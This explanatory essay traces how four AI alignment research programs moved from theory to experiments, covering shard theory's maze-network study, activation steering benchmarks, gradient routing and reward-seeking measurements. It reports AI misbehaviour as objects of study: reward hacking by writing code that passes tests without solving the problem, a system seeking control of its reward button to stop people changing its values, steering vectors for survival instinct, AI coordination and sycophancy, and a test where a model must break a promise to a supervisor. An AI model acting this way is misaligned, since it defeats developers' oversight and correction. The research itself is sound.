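# The move from theory to machine learning experiments in four AI alignment programs

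## What the four programs set out to do

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Between 2019 and 2023, four research programs set out to solve it by building a theory first. The programs are natural abstractions, heuristic explanations, shard theory and developmental interpretability. Their founders expected a new theory to contribute more to a solution than any list of techniques. Each program later ran experiments on real neural networks or came to rely on such experiments, some far more than others, and one has since gone back to simpler networks. Possible explanations for the shift range from a healthy response to evidence to a retreat from the original aims.

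### Neural networks, and why training is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest networks have trillions of them. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Between input and output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. It computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay fixed after training.

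Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once, which shows whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. If w is the list of all the weights and L(w) is the loss, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of slopes and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A computer repeats this many thousands of times. Developers choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the network, but not the calculation that the network performs with its final weights.

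Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no list of correct answers. The network takes actions in a game or a conversation, and a scoring rule or a human judge assigns a reward. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions like those that led to high reward become more likely.

Both procedures check behaviour only in the situations that arise in training. A company might train a network to spot forged invoices using examples in which every forgery came from a new supplier and every genuine invoice came from an old one. A network that detects forgery and a network that only detects new suppliers would have the same loss on these examples, so the company couldn't use the loss to tell them apart. The second network would miss a forged invoice from an old supplier.

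The same gap could do much more harm in powerful AI systems. A system may behave well because it pursues the intended goal, or because good behaviour earns reward while someone is checking. Paul Christiano, who founded one of the four programs, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalties for bad behaviour could produce models that simply try harder to avoid the penalty. Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* (2026), the launch statement of a nonprofit that grew partly out of another of the programs, calls for principled reasons to believe that good behaviour under controlled conditions will carry over to conditions that developers cannot easily control.

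### The founding plans

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began publishing on abstraction around 2019, and David Lorell later joined the work. In a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (episode 15), Wentworth described coming to the subject from biology and finance. Biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and made decisions, yet their models are systems of equations with no goals or beliefs, and neural networks pose the same difficulty. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. If that is right, a researcher with the right mathematics could find familiar concepts inside a network. Human values would also be easier to specify, since people care about things like trees and windows, and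 hardly at all about quantum fields. Wentworth put theory first because theorems about a badly chosen concept require many assumptions and prove little, but still used real systems as a source of intuitions and corrections. For example, standard theorems suggested that a market nobody can exploit must behave like a single agent maximising a single measure of value. Even ideal markets do not, and Wentworth concluded that the theorems needed repair.

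Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that began with one researcher and reported having two in early 2022. It aimed for alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked inside. Its best-known early problem was eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal while its internal calculations reflect the burglary. The problem is how to extract that information. The visitor found the idea sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC came to pursue it through heuristic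 explanations, which are formal but unproved arguments about why a network behaves as it does. A computer could use them to estimate the network's behaviour.

Christiano explained the choice to start with theory in *My research methodology* (2021). Most alignment techniques depend on what networks happen to learn, which could change as the networks grow. Christiano therefore looked for a training algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it would lead to strategic deception, and put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. Thinking up such a story is often quicker than establishing how an algorithm behaves in practice, so a theorist can discard many ideas without building them. ARC concedes that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic networks. Christiano also expected that, even after a theoretical success, applied work would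 probably outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

Shard theory dates from 2022. That July, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues began *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that describes values as learned influences on decisions, or shards, each active only in certain contexts. Pope and Turner were the main theorists. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain. The brain credits the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and those thoughts gain influence over later choices. *Shard Theory: An Overview* states the scientific goal as explaining how reinforcement schedules relate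 to the values a learner ends up with. The practical hope, described in *The shard theory alignment scheme*, was to instil a chosen value, such as niceness or a willingness to accept correction, in a powerful language model.

The case for theory came partly from Turner's earlier work. Turner had spent about three years proving theorems about when ideal agents seek power, and came to think that those papers wrongly treated an agent's reward as its goal. Pope and Turner saw what they thought were similar errors in the standard arguments about AI risk, so they went back to the question of how learning produces values. They could use humans as evidence on that question without running new experiments. Daniel Filan's AXRP interview with Pope (2023) began with why anyone working on AI should study how people come to value things.

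Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda behind developmental interpretability. In late October 2023, Jesse Hoogland and others launched an organisation, Timaeus, to pursue it. The program builds on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Its founders hoped that the important structures in a network form in distinct transitions during training. Tools that detect and locate those transitions might then let developers prevent dangerous capabilities or values from forming. Theory came first because Watanabe's mathematics already existed and supplied precise quantities to look for, but experiments followed almost immediately. In its first progress update, Timaeus listed as a main uncertainty whether anyone could estimate those quantities at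 sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. The founders said the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody had shown how common such transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment.

| Program | Founding year | First experiment on a trained network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | 2019 | Followed the early theorems; tests by Wentworth and Lorell and by outside groups | Independent work by Wentworth and Lorell |
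| Heuristic explanations | 2021 | 2024, on rare outputs of small language models | Christiano again leads ARC, which studies random and small trained networks |
| Shard theory | 2022 | 2023, on a maze-solving network | No formal version; Turner's group develops new techniques |
| Developmental interpretability | 2023 | 2023, on a toy network | Timaeus's founders have joined Resolution |

The programs have moved in different directions. In 2024 Timaeus scaled its main techniques up to models with billions of parameters. ARC had also begun to study language models by then, but according to a note on *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, the team has since moved to theory on simpler networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the new goal as estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling can. In the shard theory program, the page for applicants to Turner's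 mentoring group, MATS's *Team Shard*, begins with new techniques and adds that a theory-minded recruit might "help us formalize shard theory itself".

Resolution combines researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, and plans to pursue theory and experiment together. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

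### Test, measurement and method

An experiment can contribute to a theory in different ways, only some of which could show that the theory is wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that every network that learns to play chess well keeps a running count of each side's pieces in its activations.

A test is an experiment whose result could be evidence against a core claim. For example, the researcher trains thirty networks to play well and searches each one for the count. If ten of them lack it, the belief that every network that plays well has the count is false.

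A measurement estimates a quantity that the theory defines. For example, a researcher might define a network's "foresight" as the number of moves ahead for which its activations already hold the piece count, and find a foresight of three in one network and seven in another. Both figures may be accurate and useful for comparing networks, but neither could have shown the theory to be wrong, because the theory made no prediction about them.

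A method is a technique that works whether or not the theory is true. Suppose a researcher looking for a piece count in a chess network's activations discovers that adding a certain list of numbers to them makes the network play more cautiously. Developers of a chess program can use this technique right away. Its success is weak evidence about piece counts, because it would probably also work under many other accounts of how networks play chess.

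One experiment can fill several of these roles, depending on what the researcher committed to beforehand. If the theory had predicted that stronger players show more foresight, the same measurement would also have been a test. A test is weaker if any failure can be blamed on a poor search. When Wentworth said on AXRP that natural abstractions should be visible inside neural networks, Filan added, "If we're good enough at looking." Wentworth agreed. A failed search then doesn't show whether the hypothesis or the search was at fault, unless someone has said in advance how good the search must be.

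### Three explanations for the move to experiments

The researchers may have turned to experiments to find out whether their theories were true, and changed the theories when the results came in. Resolution describes this loop as the normal pattern of science, in which a theory explains some experiments, yields predictions, and is tested by further experiments. If so, a program should have published a claim, got a result that contradicted or sharpened it, and then published a different claim because of that result.

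Deadlines and money could also explain the move from theory to experiments. Many researchers shortened their timelines (their estimates of how soon AI will exceed humans at most intellectual work), and someone who expects to have five years has little reason to work on a theory that needs fifteen. Funders and employers may also prefer results they can see. If these pressures were the cause, projects changed when a forecast, a grant or a job changed, regardless of the latest experimental results.

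It is also possible that the original problems were too hard and the researchers drifted towards work that gave results. If so, an aim that was prominent in the founding documents would be missing from later ones, even though nobody had solved the problem or shown it to be impossible or misconceived. Experiments alone are not evidence of such a drift, because Christiano planned for them and Timaeus began with them.

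More than one of these explanations can be true of the same program. For example, a researcher might turn to experiments because time seems short, and then run one that refutes a claim they were attached to. Dates help separate the causes, as do the reasons people gave at the time, which deserve more weight than reasons they gave years later.

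## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's habits during training and usually doesn't become the agent's goal. Shard theory starts from this claim, which contradicts the textbook description of a reinforcement learning agent as something that tries to maximise its reward. Many researchers had expected very capable AI systems to fit that description.

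### What reward does in training

The argument is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the simplest training rules that Turner had in mind. An agent in situation s takes action a, to which its network gave the probability π(a|s), and then receives reward R. The rule replaces the weights w with

w + ηR∇log π(a|s),

where η again sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes that action more likely in that situation. A larger reward means a larger change, and reward does nothing else. The network doesn't need to receive R as an input, and nothing in the rule gives it a representation of reward.

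Turner's example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care more about pizza and company but hardly any more about reward itself. Someone who kept thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might end up caring about reward itself. Turner accepted that some people are partly like this, but expected caring about reward to be a secondary motive in AI systems.

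The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But that would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish lying around, so its existing tendencies make it less likely to do so. Pope added that such a system would probably still seek control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

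One objection is that training keeps whatever earns more reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner answered that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main goal. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training. LawrenceC, who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, replied that as training covers more tasks, fewer things other than reward itself stay perfectly correlated with reward. A defender of shard theory responded with the example of AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. If a glitch in the game awarded a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions, training would never select for exploiting it, because the system would never stumble on the sequence.

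Turner has narrowed the original claim twice. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which isn't generally true of this family of training rules, and replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without a learned model of the world.

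### How one reward could build two goals

If reward strengthens habits in the situations where it arrives, an agent with a varied history should end up with many shards. Pope and Turner described a baby who first learns to grab juice that is in view, then learns to turn around when the juice is behind it, and later makes simple plans. At that stage the juice shard influences the planning but does no planning itself. In LawrenceC's description, the shard might bring up a memory of drinking juice if doing so has led to plans with more juice in the past.

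A simpler case is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze, where the trainer always puts the cheese somewhere near the top-right corner. The mouse wanders until it finds the cheese, and the update then makes the moves on that route more likely in similar situations. Over thousands of mazes, most of the moves that lead to reward go towards the top right, and the last few in each maze go towards cheese close by. Strengthening either tendency raises the reward, so both can grow. They rarely conflict in training, because the first brings the mouse to the region where the second applies.

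Then the trainer puts the cheese somewhere else. An agent whose only goal was reaching cheese would go to it every time, as would an agent that sought reward and knew where reward came from. An agent whose only goal was reaching the corner would ignore the cheese. Shard theory predicts that the mouse will sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It should go to the cheese more often when the situation resembles those in which moving towards cheese earned reward, which means when the cheese is close to the mouse or the corner.

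### The network and the recorded predictions

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained fifteen networks on mazes like this to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Turner's mentoring group chose one of the fifteen and published its first results in March 2023, in the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account that October in a paper with the same title.

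The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in one of four directions or staying put. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In training, the cheese lay on a random free square in the top-right 5×5 region. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. By the end of training on 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

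Before releasing any results, Turner (as TurnTrout) published a list of questions about the network in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) and invited outsiders to answer them. Turner promised to share the findings whether or not they were impressive. Each team member had recorded predictions during the project, and the team planned to publish them in a later post.

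One of those predictions, which appeared with the March results, was that the mouse's behaviour would depend on its straight-line distance from the cheese, ignoring walls, as well as on the number of steps needed to reach it. Turner expected this because cheese that looks close resembles the cheese in rewarded situations. An agent that simply maximises reward, and values it less the longer it takes to arrive, should respond to the number of steps but not to the straight-line distance. Testing this was the only experiment on the mouse's behaviour that Turner had proposed before the project began.

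### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical formula based on three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The team left out each distance in turn to see how much it contributed to the predictions.

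| Distances in the formula | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most to the formula's predictions, as shard theory would suggest. The straight-line distance from fork to cheese, the subject of Turner's advance prediction, adds only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the number of steps, because the two have a correlation of 0.886. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the formula to thirteen of the fifteen networks, which were trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. The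 straight-line effect had the predicted direction in nine networks, was absent in three and was reversed in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all thirteen. Turner later regretted making the straight-line effect a headline result.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the picture. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team visually identified ten more channels that tracked the cheese's location.

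To test whether these eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze while replacing the channels' values with those from another maze. If they do, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

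The contrast was weaker when averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes. The swap shifted move probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner had expected a clearer difference if those eleven channels depended only on the cheese.

Next, the team moved the signal by hand, setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Turner had a hunch that this would work but tried it before recording a prediction.

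Mini and colleagues measured how well the edits worked by taking the direct route from the start to a target square and finding the probability of the correct move at each step. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

(π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ))^(1/t)

for a route of t steps. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are figures for each step. At 0.695 a step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without any deviation only about 3% of the time. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network probably has other parts that track cheese.

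Some targets were much harder to reach than others. With edits to the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. When a reader asked how often the edits worked in the largest mazes, a team member guessed 50% for targets in the top left and 14% for those in the bottom right.

The team's other technique used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. The team recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, and again with it removed. The difference between the two is the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it at every step in 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding it had no effect. Adding a second vector drew the mouse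 towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

Grietzer suspected that subtracting the cheese vector stopped the network from detecting the cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese. It would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector did make the mouse behave exactly as if there were no cheese, but in a few it didn't.

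### Which claims the maze could test

In the discussion under the March post, the team named several claims of shard theory that they thought the results supported. One was that an agent has multiple goals that become active in different contexts. A mouse that always went to the cheese, or always to the corner, would have counted against this claim. But many people who had never relied on shard theory expected the same outcome. Of the four outsiders who gave Turner a probability that the network had a single objective, three said 10% or less and one said 80%.

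A single, more complicated goal might also explain the behaviour. The team described an agent that gains a little value at each step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and that discounts later value. They doubted that this would fit the data in detail but thought it deserved a fair test. The straight-line effect was meant to rule out simple goals of this kind, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. That effect is the least certain of the three, so the evidence against a single goal is weaker than it would seem from the 82.4% figure.

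Even a well-established straight-line effect would have had other explanations. One of the outside forecasters predicted it from the network's design. The layers combine only neighbouring parts of the picture, so the network may learn "go to the cheese when it is nearby" most easily. This forecaster had discussed the results with the team, so the prediction wasn't fully independent.

The team also claimed that past rewards reveal which goal will be active in a given situation. The strong influence of the distance from cheese to corner supports this, although the team studied existing networks and didn't use the theory to train one with a chosen mixture of goals. A third claim was that each goal consists of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 affected it across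 more of the maze. A reader asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of a motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually break down into such mechanical steps. The edits are consistent with both interpretations, so they can't show which is right.

Turner thought the results refuted the most confident versions of the view that training selects goals that maximise reward. The network acquired a tendency to go to the top-right region, although going there earns no reward by itself when the cheese could be on any of the region's squares. Another reader doubted that anyone held such a strong version of the view, since it would predict networks that memorise their training mazes.

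The maze couldn't test the central claim of *Reward is not the optimization target*, because it had no reward button and the only way to get reward was to reach the cheese. Seeking reward and seeking cheese would have looked the same. The maze couldn't test the account of planning either. A team member thought it practically impossible for a network of this design to learn an explicit search for the best route, so a planner with one goal was hardly a possible outcome.

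The experiment shows that training on a single reward can produce a network whose behaviour is best predicted by more than one goal. A team member retrained the network and saw similar behaviour, and even a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner. The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is in stronger systems. One critic offered to bet at even odds that Dreamer, a more modern reinforcement learning method, would produce a mouse that reached the cheese in over 90% of new mazes. The critic also expected slightly more varied training to remove the attraction to the corner.

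### Is shard theory more than a set of heuristics?

Other critics thought shard theory had too little content for any experiment to confirm. One alignment researcher complained that it was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Many machine learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, already assume that a network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. On this view, shard theory renames these heuristics and leaves out the most interesting question, which is how simple heuristics combine into an agent that pursues goals coherently across many situations.

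A second researcher considered shard theory an improvement on earlier pictures but objected that it doesn't explain how simple rules turn into something like rational agents, which was the original mystery about advanced AI. In the theory, a shard starts training as a rule such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it". By the end of training, shards have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another.

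This objection matters for safety because, if coherent agents do emerge from shards, the older worries about a powerful system with a single goal could then apply again. A maze-solving network that never becomes a coherent agent is not evidence against those worries.

Turner replied that "a set of heuristics" usually suggests shallow statistical rules. Shard theory is about interlocking rules that gradually build up intelligence, and about the order in which they form. Turner had also written once, in some detail, about how an agent made of shards might become coherent. But Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, and had been trying to write out, in rough code, how such an agent would reflect on its own plans.

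Turner also conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, because it wasn't yet making precise predictions. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* similarly treats it as a set of related claims that people should judge separately.

### Why Turner turned to experiments

In the same exchange, Turner explained why the theoretical work had stopped. Turner had got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material. Some readers said that everyone already knew the ideas in the posts, or that they had invented them long ago, and Turner felt that these readers hadn't understood them. Theoretical progress also seemed less important while nobody had confirmed a basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations. Turner "decided to just get results empirically".

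Only the last of these reasons is about evidence, while the others are about exhaustion and a frustrating audience. Turner doesn't mention a funder or a deadline. He gave this account after the maze results were out, when it was easy to present the experiment as the natural next step.

On 1 April 2023, three weeks after the first maze results, Turner published an April Fools' post, *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*. Developers split the files of large models into pieces called shards, and Turner announced that shard theory was correct because the language model GPT-NeoX-20B had exactly 46 of them. In the post, Turner regrets spending months arguing online when downloading a model and looking at it would have settled the matter, and tells readers to find ways to test their beliefs. The joke had a serious basis, since the 2022 overview in *Shard Theory* had already said that researchers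 could test some of the theory's confident predictions immediately.

Turner was equally impatient in the March post, and saw little point in reading up on earlier work or building a theory before testing a promising idea. The cheese vector came from this way of working and was the first idea the team tried for editing the network. It is a method in the previous section's terms, since it could work under any theory in which the network represents the cheese somewhere in its activations. In January 2023, after seeing it succeed in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same technique could quickly change a language model's values.

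## Activation steering and later evidence on shard theory

Researchers computed the cheese vector by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. They can do a similar subtraction with a language model by running it on two contrasting texts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) calls this technique activation addition. Many other groups have since tested and extended it.

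### How activation addition works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called activations, and each layer of the model in turn updates these lists. In GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model the team started with, each list has 1,600 numbers.

To build a steering vector, the researcher chooses a layer and runs the model on one text with the desired property and another with its opposite. Call the activations entering that layer h₊ for the first text and h₋ for the second. When a user's prompt later produces activations h at the same layer, the researcher replaces them with

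h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

and lets the model carry on. The coefficient c sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose each list had only three numbers. The text "Love" gives (2, 1, 0) and the text "Hate" gives (−1, 1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0, −1). With c = 2 this becomes (6, 0, −2). If the user's prompt gives (1, 4, 2), the next layer receives (7, 4, 0). The prompt's middle number stays at 4 because the middle number is the same for both texts. In a real model, the subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two texts share, such as being a single English word, and leave the difference in sentiment.

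Turner and colleagues made one vector by subtracting GPT-2-XL's activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from its activations on "I talk about weddings constantly". With this vector added, the model continued a story about meeting a friend by talking about a wedding. When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

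The showcase examples are weaker evidence than these counts. The team tried many pairs of texts and, for each pair that worked, published the most compelling of the first three results. It also listed some failures. Several of the striking examples came from Turner's first hour with the technique.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the technique more systematic. Turner was one of the authors. They used hundreds of pairs for each behaviour. Both texts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference over N pairs,

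v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, yᵢ⁻)],

where a gives the activations at the answer, pᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers. Averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual questions. The researchers then add a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the answer showing each behaviour. The prompt instructed the model to show the behaviour.

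| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

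The vector alone did better than the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and adding it to the prompt helped on five. The sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy on these questions, though it worked as intended when the model wrote freely. The team also compared steering with fine-tuning (further training on examples). On three of the seven behaviours, steering a fine-tuned model pushed its behaviour further in both directions than fine-tuning alone.

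### Reliability, and the comparison with prompting

Averages like these can hide many failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the same technique on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using 36 sets of questions. The vector made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked best when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When they were scattered, their average described no single behaviour well.

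Related techniques have had similar trouble. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models.

The largest early comparison with prompting was less favourable to steering than the Llama 2 results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model bring 500 concepts into their answers. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, addressing the user's request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignored the question would score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, averaged 0.615,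 and full fine-tuning averaged 0.676 on a smaller set of concepts. A steering vector built from the difference between two averages, as in the Llama 2 work, averaged 0.239.

Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the steering vector scored 0.24 on both. Prompting works better on models that are better at following instructions, which may be why steering looked stronger on older models. The same kind of vector was among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so finding the right direction isn't always enough to control what the model writes.

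How well steering works also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared broad instructions, such as expressing autonomy, with narrow ones, such as using the word "self-authored". In the larger Gemma model, steering with a difference of averages scored 3.10 out of 4 for broad personality traits, while a simple prompt scored 2.99. For the narrowest personality instructions, steering scored 0.05 and prompting scored 3.17.

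Newer techniques have closed some of the gap. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many candidate concepts. By choosing and labelling these concepts more carefully, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's *AxBench* score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering methods to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations.

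*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and also measured damage to fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Steering has not succeeded as a general replacement for prompting, but users can turn its strength up or down, and stronger settings sometimes expressed the concept more fully than a prompt could.

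### What shard theory contributed to the new techniques

Turner and colleagues speculated that activation addition changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". This is the language of shard theory, which also suggested the experiment. If different situations activate different influences within an agent, someone might be able to activate one directly. However, shard theory didn't predict which vectors would work, and the technique didn't depend on the theory. The team's own explanation was that networks represent features of their input as directions in their activations. Researchers had used such directions to add smiles to generated faces as early as 2016.

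Turner then worked on techniques that change training itself. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues including Turner, introduced one that lets developers choose which weights each training example may adjust, whereas in ordinary training every example can adjust every weight. For instance, developers could confine what a model learns about dangerous viruses to one part of the network and delete that part after training. The team also trained a reinforcement learning agent with separate modules for different behaviours.

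Shard theory describes agents as collections of separable influences, so it plausibly inspired gradient routing. But gradient routing creates the separation deliberately, so its success isn't evidence that ordinary training produces shards. Others have pursued the same aim without the theory. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a December 2025 project on confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights and a July 2026 project on modules that developers can switch on and off.

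*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), by Irpan, Turner and colleagues, depends even less on shard theory. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt the same way whether or not it contained an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about the user's opinion. One version of the training matched the model's answers across the two prompts, and another matched its activations. Both reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Shard theory also emphasises that context changes behaviour, but someone who had seen a chatbot give in to a leading question could have proposed this training without the theory.

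*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, again including Turner, came closer to the theory. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers told a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers with the instruction removed. The model then cheated more often. Its honest answers still came with reasoning about how to cheat, and training strengthened that reasoning.

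This fits shard theory's claim that what an agent learns depends on the thoughts behind its actions as well as on the outcomes. But an account of learning without shards would also predict this result, because the training consisted of imitating text that included the reasoning.

### Do language models learn to seek reward?

The maze experiments couldn't test Turner's claim that reward usually doesn't become an agent's goal. Language models can reason about the programs that grade them, so researchers can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

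In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

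For each saved version, they made two copies and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded completing tasks at all costs. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership demanded, but never showed a model acting on either.

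Both copies then received a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish only by breaking that promise.

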